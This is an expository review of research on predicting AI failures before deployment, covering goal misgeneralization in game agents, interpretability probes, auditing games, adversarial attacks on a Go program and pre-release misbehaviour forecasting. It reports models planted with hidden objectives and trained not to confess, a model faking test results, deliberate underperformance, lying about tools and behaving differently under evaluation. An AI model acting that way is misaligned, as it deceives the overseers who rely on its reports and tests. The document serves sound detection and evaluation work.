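A later layer of the same network has a channel that seems easier to interpret. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that, in mazes like those in training, high values in this channel almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. The test used mazes where the mouse stood at a fork and the channel's total was above 30:

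| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39% |
| The mouse goes up | 99.7% | 95% |

When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up, which usually led it to the corner. Setting the channel to zero confirmed that it influenced the mouse. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful, the mouse found the cheese 52 percent of the time with the channel set to zero and 40 percent of the time with it on.

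Anyone who labels this channel from training mazes faces the same underspecification as the training algorithm did. "The cheese is up" and "the corner is up" fit those mazes almost equally well, and examining the channel instead of the mouse's behaviour doesn't help tell them apart. Testing labels for the channel, like testing labels for behaviour, requires a situation where the cheese and the corner are in different directions. The tested label was useful because it led to the correct prediction that switching off the channel would help when the cheese was at the bottom.

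### Good news in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*, before the experiments with moved coins were published. They used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it, to study the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level. Coins generally raised the estimate, while saws and enemies lowered it.

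Their agent failed about one level in 200, and they could usually explain the failures they examined. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it, and the agent, which has no memory, moved too far in mid-air and hit the saw. These explanations came after the fact and concerned capability failures. In a more demanding test, they used their analysis to damage the network in a chosen way. When they removed the feature that detected saws, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. But making the saws invisible to the original network raised its losses to 32.2 percent, so the edited network could still detect many saws by other means.

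The analysis was less useful for predicting the agent's goal. It highlighted coins as a good sign, which gave some reason to expect the agent to go after them. But when the researchers who moved the coin ran the same network in their altered levels, it went past the coin, as their own agents did.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying difficulty. Because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, attribution can divide the credit between them in many ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give almost the same estimate in every training level but quite different estimates for a coin in the middle of a level.

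Hilton and colleagues also suspected that networks form features people can interpret only where the training situations vary enough. Two researchers judged features from networks trained on different numbers of levels, and on average they found 20 percent interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84 percent after training on 100,000. The researchers could partly guess which network they were looking at, and Hilton and colleagues call the idea "highly unproven". If the idea is right, it would make goals harder to read from a network's features. Proxy goals such as "go right" arise because something never varies in training, and that is where a network would be least likely to develop separate features for the proxy and the intended goal.

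Related methods have still exposed weaknesses. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used them to examine reward functions that networks had learned from people, and found that these functions often relied on incidental details.

### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to train an agent whose policy is readable from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which uses reward to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. With redundant branches removed, the trees averaged about 50 questions and actions.

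They trained one agent in DistShift, a small grid room where the lava never moves and the goal is always in the top right corner. The agent solved the room consistently, but its tree contained only a rule to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and a rule against stepping into lava. They concluded from this that the agent had not learned the task. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, its new tree included a rule for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed rooms.

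In this case, researchers identified a proxy from the finished agent before testing it in a new setting. They also learned more from the tree than they could have from the training plan. A forecaster who knew only that the goal never moved might have predicted that the agent would head for the top right corner. But the tree contained no destination, so the agent had no "goal" to find.

This example is easy because DistShift is designed to test for this kind of failure and the researchers knew what to look for. The tree also checks for recognisable objects in the squares around the agent. A tree that checked the brightness of single pixels would be much harder to read. Making an agent readable can also make it perform worse. SYMPOL did about as well as ordinary networks in most of the grid rooms, but in a lunar landing game its average score was −57, against 241 for a network.

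Translating a trained network into a tree can produce a different, much worse policy, so someone reading the tree may not be studying what the network does. On a pendulum-balancing task, one such tree scored −1,251, while the original network scored −191.

Ordinary networks occasionally contain something almost as explicit. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found channels that hold the planned route, connections that extend the route and turn it at walls, and what they call "sort of a value function" for choosing between directions. An observer can read part of the plan before the agent carries it out, but only for the puzzle the agent has been given. To find out what it would plan in a different kind of puzzle, researchers have to give it one, and they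 could then learn what it does by watching it play.

### A robot and the word "not"

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for the goal of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Using a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, they trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from OpenVLA's activations which task the robot would complete. Then they gave the robot prohibitions, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove".

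The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts and stalled in the other 25. The probe's readings from inside the network were similar for an instruction and its negation, so it correctly pointed to the forbidden task in the 95 attempts but also pointed to it in all 25 attempts where the robot stalled. A rule that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done as well.

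The network did represent the word "not". A separate probe could distinguish it from neutral words of the same length perfectly in layer 4 and with 87 percent accuracy in layer 16. Yet the prohibition had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. Predicting that the robot would obey because the network represented "not" would have been wrong most of the time.

A goal may be hard to change at a layer where a probe can read it. Adding a fixed pattern to the activations for the instruction at layer 8 switched the robot to another task in 12 of 18 attempts. At layers 12 to 20, the probe could still read the goal, but fixed patterns and one-time replacements never switched the task in 158 attempts. The model produces each movement as a series of numbers, and it can still draw on the unedited instruction while computing the later ones.

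Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the instruction partway through a task, and the robot followed the new one only 35 percent of the time. Here the internal probe did help identify the attempts in which the robot would not comply, with an AUROC of 0.88 among attempts with the same pair of tasks. An outside probe, which received only the camera image and the text of the instruction, reached 0.87. The study covers one model in one scene, but anyone who claims to have found a useful internal goal should have to show that it predicts behavior better than an outside probe does.

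### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers often test their methods on language models in an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the reward (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). In another 2025 game, outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

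People who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and training not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. These are some of the average success rates:

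| What the investigator had | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Answers produced while pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. They draw varied text from the model, as constructed tests of behaviour also do. Tools that use the internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The training against confessing targeted what the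 models said, but it apparently also made their internals harder to examine.

Internal evidence sometimes helped the investigator discover a model's behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which identified features about regulation. Choosing the opening words of the model's answers was more effective, succeeding in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found relevant features about the input and output of programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

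Better tools may change these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new way of steering activations towards honesty. With this method, the investigator found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 42 to 44 percent without any steering. The document-trained models are the easier half of the 56, so this does not show that the method would work on the harder half.

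Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, and only 7 reliably showed their planted behaviour. The paper's method, which involves fine-tuning the model under investigation, uncovered the behaviour in all 7.

A method that successfully finds a model's goal may depend on knowing that goal in advance. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to pursue objectives such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers found features whose strongest examples named the dessert, and suppressing such features reduced the planted behaviours from 100 percent to zero. But they found the features by comparing prompts that brought out each objective with prompts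 that did not. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have those two sets of prompts.

### What the decision depends on

Predicting what a model will do with a new input is a different task from identifying a planted objective. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of prediction directly, using 720 small language models trained to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might decide whether to violate a safety policy based on the level of oversight and whether logging was on, while eight other facts in the input made no difference. A forecaster saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others.

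Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When they were false or missing, the best of these tools, which measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit, because their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones the decision depended on.

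Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *I* be the average information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the forecaster can already get from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. Measured in natural units, this information can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(*I* / 2).

If the tool only reveals what the forecaster could learn by asking the model, *I* and the gain are both zero. A tool that identifies a hidden objective therefore needs to be compared with careful questioning of the model before it gets credit for the discovery.

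### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to have an odd habit tends to leave obvious traces. For instance, if a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active inside it but appear nowhere in the conversation. A proxy goal that arises in ordinary training may not leave such obvious traces.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied mistakes and oddities that language models produced without special training. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to forecast whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

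The forecaster did no better with any of three internal tools than by reading the conversation. One of the tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* recommends the method for auditing because it can reveal information that a model has but leaves out of its output. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described the first as causing the second in only 0.6 percent of the cases where a change altered the behaviour.

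This is a stricter test than most auditing games. The researchers did not let the forecaster edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. One limitation is that nobody knows how accurate a perfect forecaster could have been without making such edits. The tools may also improve, though Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that training these autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

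Training may help a model report what drives its own behaviour, but the model seems to have no advantage over other models in learning to do this. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of experiments that varied the prompt, and the models became much better at predicting when a change to the prompt would change their own answers. A different model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

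## Can constructed tests find the failure first?

A tester can find out which of two goals an agent has learned, without looking inside it, by building a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior and watching what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues did this with the moved coin and the passable wall in CoinRun. Such tests take little effort, and their results are easy to interpret.

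But the tester must already suspect the proxy goal, or at least suspect that some feature of the training matters. CoinRun's designers tested agents on unfamiliar levels, but nobody found the failure until another team thought to move the coin. Researchers have tried several ways to rely less on such guesses.

### Asking for rival goals

Armstrong and colleagues used a program called ACE to propose two rival rewards in CoinRun, one for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. Similar published methods train several models that all fit the labelled data, and penalise them for agreeing on new, unlabelled data. Performance improved most when a person chose between the two rewards, but an agent trained on their average, which required no such choice, still collected 65.42 percent of the coins, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent.

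However, ACE worked out the rival goals by exploring 50 levels in which a person had already moved the coin. If the coin had been at the far right in those levels too, they would not have distinguished the two candidates.

A language model can suggest what to vary in a test. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused the training of a maze agent trained with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. They gave GPT-4 a description of the game and samples of the agent's runs, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training did not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching its usual location. It also named other possible flaws, which the researchers set aside, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how many false alarms accompanied each correct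 warning. The original maze experiment was also already public, and descriptions of it may have been in GPT-4's training data.

The researchers then let the agent run in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs. For the last third of training, still in the original mazes, a reward learned from GPT-4's preferences replaced the game's own reward. This improved the agent's performance in new mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It did not help when the region had size 1. GPT-4 had identified the problem, but in those training mazes going to the cheese still meant going to the corner.

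### Searching for regret

Another approach looks for situations in which the agent does much worse than it could have done, whatever the reason. The shortfall is called regret. If *V*(*π*, *θ*) is the average reward that policy *π* earns on level *θ*, and *V*\*(*θ*) is the most that any policy could earn there, the regret is

*G*(*π*, *θ*) = *V*\*(*θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*).

In the five-square corridor, an agent that always goes right has zero regret on every training level. With the coin on square 1 and the agent on square 3, the best possible score is 8 and this agent scores −6, so its regret is 14. Even if such levels are too rare to affect the average score much, a search for the highest regret would find one of them without anyone having to guess that the agent always goes right.

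Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this into a training method. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax-regret training aims to minimise the policy's worst regret over all available levels. A second part of the training program, called the adversary, keeps selecting levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those.

The guarantee holds because a policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within *ε* of that, the policy's regret is at most *ε* on each level, and therefore at most *ε* on average over any mix of those levels, including whatever mix the agent meets in use. The argument doesn't depend on a particular proxy goal, but it assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels, that the reward is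 correct there, and that the adversary can choose the levels the agent will meet in use. If the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, the guarantee weakens, because there may be no policy that does well on every level.

Real adversaries search less thoroughly. The simpler of the two tested sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on them and stores those with the highest estimates. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels and updates the estimates. Once the agent masters a stored level, its regret on that level falls and a harder one replaces it. The other adversary, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels.

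The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001 to 10 percent. In a maze where the cheese was nearly always in a corner, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the corner unless the share was around 10 percent. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough to prevent many of the misses. All the regret-based methods worked in this maze at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training already succeeded at 1 percent. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level.

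Without that program, the method had to estimate the best possible score, and it used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. This estimate is least reliable when the agent has always failed in the same way. It caused trouble in the third game, a version of keys and chests in which the distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a level allows 3 points but the agent spends too much time on keys and has never scored more than 1. The estimated regret is then near zero, so the adversary discards the level most worth keeping. ACCEL with this estimate did worse in that game than ordinary training.

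The adversary also can't choose a level it has no way to produce. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Whoever writes the editing rules must therefore list what can change, but doesn't need to know which changes matter. Writing that list is easier than guessing the proxy. It is feasible for mazes but much harder for an agent that works on the open internet.

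Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places, and mapped the cheese positions where each agent succeeded and failed. A tester could make such a map for any trained agent, but low scores may come from either a capability failure or a proxy goal, and someone would have to watch the runs to tell which.

### Adversaries for finished agents

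When failures are rare even in familiar situations, random testing can easily miss them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a second network to predict from the starting pose whether the agent would fall. A fully trained agent falls too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used the many falls from earlier versions of the agent. A tester could then draw many starting poses and run only the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

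The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. The tester runs risky starts more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for this by giving falls from them less weight. If a start is ten times as likely to be chosen, a fall from it counts a tenth as much. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, took 15,000 episodes this way instead of 510,000. A poor predictor can make the estimate very noisy, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as the predictor never rules out a start that could lead to a fall.

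The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, so it is better suited to capability failures than to proxy goals. An early CoinRun agent dies on saws and enemies, and a predictor trained on its runs would learn to find levels where these are difficult. But no version of the agent would have met a coin in the middle of a level, and Uesato and colleagues allowed only starting conditions from the training distribution, so their search would not have included such levels.

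In a two-player game, researchers can search for failures by training an opponent to exploit the agent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The most successful opponent got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe and then lost. The attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. Nobody had found this weakness in ordinary play. It is a capability failure, because KataGo was clearly still playing to win.

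KataGo's developers began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022 to try to remove the failure. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network they released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games without searching ahead. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against later versions. One won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 27 percent when it searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's account for a general audience. After the developers added these games to the training as well, another ring attack beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games, even at 65,536 positions.

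Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to withstand it. The final network nearly always beat the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended network, and it won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, didn't remove the weakness either, so the inductive bias of convolutional networks can't be its only cause.

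These results are discouraging for fixing KataGo but rather encouraging for forecasting its failures. A forecaster who predicted after 2022 that some variant of the ring attack would beat the next version would have been right about each of these defences, without knowing which variant. But knowing about the ring attack did not help anyone foresee a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The attacker won 91 percent of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

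### Robots that nobody has to run

Testing a robot takes people and equipment, and some tests are dangerous. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict how a robot arm would cope with changed conditions without running it in them. They had trained two policies to grasp objects on a table, and each succeeded about 65 percent of the time in normal conditions. Their method works as follows:

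1. Take photographs from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary episodes.
2. Have an image generator edit them, for instance to turn the light blue or put a person beside the table. A second model discards edits that don't show the requested change.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one lies from those of familiar images.
4. Count an image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold, and predict a success rate of one minus the share of abnormal images.

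The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the correct success rate in normal conditions. If a policy succeeds 65 percent of the time in those conditions, about 35 percent of ordinary images count as abnormal. If 80 percent of the images with blue light count as abnormal, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20 percent.

The predictions were compared with more than 500 real trials in 12 changed conditions. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the conditions was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. Some of that error is measurement noise, since about 20 trials per condition can't give a much more precise success rate. The forecasts for one policy correctly put the table's height among the most harmful changes. Changing it by a few centimetres cut the success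 rate to about 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made little difference, which is the reverse of what many people would have guessed.

The researchers then collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success. Retraining on these data made success there two to seven times as high, so the forecasts were good enough to show where more training would help.

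This method measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not whether the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. It can't detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object. It might also miss a failure like the one in CoinRun. If a policy ignores the coin, moving the coin may hardly alter the policy's internal representation, and the method would then predict success.

Simulating the whole episode avoids that problem, because the tester can see where the robot goes. A learned world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movements. The policy responds to the predicted images with new movements, and the cycle repeats. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo to do this and checked its predictions against over 1,600 real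 trials.

For their best policy, they changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or replaced the object to be moved with an unfamiliar one. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was calculated from only four kinds of change. The predicted rates were too low throughout.

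The videos also showed how the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana, and a significant share of the failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. This comes close to identifying a proxy goal, something like "move the object you know". The researchers didn't need to suspect that goal beforehand, only to include unfamiliar objects among their changes. In scenes designed to be hazardous, a simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt those scenes with real props. They present these as examples, so it is unclear how often a danger in the simulator turns out to be a false alarm.

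World models have improved since then, at least by the usual measure. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across policies, and the predicted mix of failure types broadly matched the real one. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies in 90 sessions each. In that test, however, the world model received each session's action sequence, which the policy had apparently chosen from real observations. Predicting whether a given sequence of movements leads to a successful grasp is easier than predicting the movements as well.

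Predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still be far off. If a simulator predicts success rates of 80, 70 and 60 percent for policies that achieve 50, 40 and 30, the correlation is 1, but every forecast is 30 points too high. Errors in this direction are common. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces the problem to generated videos in which a task ends successfully although the robot failed to grasp the object. Its improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this was measured against a conventional simulator, not real robots. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models even ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when run with fewer computing steps. A developer could use these tools to choose between two policies,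 but would need real trials before relying on a predicted success rate.

### Auditors for language models

When testing a language model, the tester can write the situation instead of building it, and another language model can do much of the writing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short description of a scenario. According to Anthropic, an auditor model plays out the scenario with the target model. The auditor can write the system message, which sets the target's role, send messages as the user, and invent tools and their results. If one approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

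Anthropic also audits its own models before release. It runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores roughly 30 aspects of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the procedure. The investigator can write the opening words of the model's answers or have the model write the part of someone other than the assistant.

Such audits can detect changes between models. The system card released with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in one of the company's Opus models. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports the best results of any Claude model to that date (the comparison covered Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5). As with the robot simulators, these comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. The scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often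 it will occur in ordinary conversations.

The handwritten scenarios also depend on the tester's guess, though to a lesser extent. An auditor model can vary the details of a scenario and follow up on anything odd, but a person chose the 1,150 starting points. Anthropic, for instance, discovered the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 only after deployment.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which suggests that tests made for shorter tasks ended too early to reveal these failures.

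Developers are trying to bring the tests closer to real use. Anthropic writes that Petri can now run a model inside the software it is deployed with. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently in it.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that covers every case can be conclusive. The corridor has only 20 arrangements of agent and coin, so a tester can run a policy in all of them. If the policy reaches the coin each time, it will always reach the coin in that corridor.

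Random testing gives a weaker but exact result. If an agent shows no failures in *N* independent runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After 300 clean runs, for example, the limit is about 1 percent. Even this can be too loose to help. When Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of their humanoid at random, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. The limit also applies only to the mix of situations that the runs came from. CoinRun's original levels never included a moved coin, so a limit based on them would not cover levels where the coin had been moved.

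No comparable formula exists for an adversarial search, because the result depends on how good the searcher is. KataGo's defended network held up against every earlier attacker but lost to a new one that took a twentieth as much effort to train as the network did. A search that finds no failure is therefore informative only if its method and budget are reported, preferably with evidence that the same search finds failures when they exist.

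Planted faults can provide that evidence. The investigator built by Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, found 35.5 percent of the hidden behaviours by chat alone and 58 percent with its best tool. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that the investigator never raises a false alarm. If the better investigator finds nothing, the chance falls to

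(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percent. With chat alone it falls only to 6.7 percent. The calculation also assumes that a behaviour nobody planted would be as easy to find as the planted ones. Some planted behaviours were much easier to find than others, though, and a developer doesn't know which of them an accidental one would resemble.

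## How well can misbehaviour rates be forecast before a language model's release?

How often ordinary users encounter misbehaviour depends on what they ask, and a company that already runs a chatbot has records of this. Williams and colleagues used such records to forecast misbehaviour rates, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, and tested it on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

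### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
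4. Add any new kind to the list, then freeze a grader for every kind on it. A grader is a language model with fixed instructions for labelling replies, and the share of replies it labels is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For example, the grader for hateful content flagged about 25 of every 100,000 simulated GPT-5.4 replies, and this rate was the forecast. After the release, it flagged 39 of every 100,000 real replies.

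The simulation produces only one reply per conversation. The earlier turns stay fixed, including the old model's replies, so the method leaves out how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

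The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will probably do so both times, and the forecast can match the outcome even though both are half the true rate. Some graders also rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and would miss a deception if that reasoning stopped revealing what the model intended.

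### Will a misbehaviour become more or less common?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, this gives 27 cases for comparing how well the prompts and the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

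Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation's advantage is much smaller: its predictions were correct in 9 of 10 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Including the cases where the real rate changed little, the simulation's predictions were correct in 20 of 27 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

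The simulation may be better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself, because a distortion that affects the simulations of the old and new models equally cancels out when they are compared. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from about 14 to 25 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from about 18 to 39. The simulation correctly predicted the increase but underestimated both rates.

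### How common will it be?

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates.

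OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates would also have given a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
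|---|---|---|---|
| Stating invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The method's clearest success is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, which nobody could have foreseen from the old rate, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5 percent.

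But the preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the old rates on average over all 20 categories, and its average log loss was slightly higher, though it had the lower loss in 11 of them. Williams and colleagues tested the average difference by recalculating it with every possible combination of signs for the 20 category differences. About 66 percent of those combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (*p* = 0.66), so the data do not support the hypothesis. The simulation did much better than the old rates on lying about tools and much worse on invented facts, and these two differences almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, but the old rates would still have had a slightly lower average loss without it.

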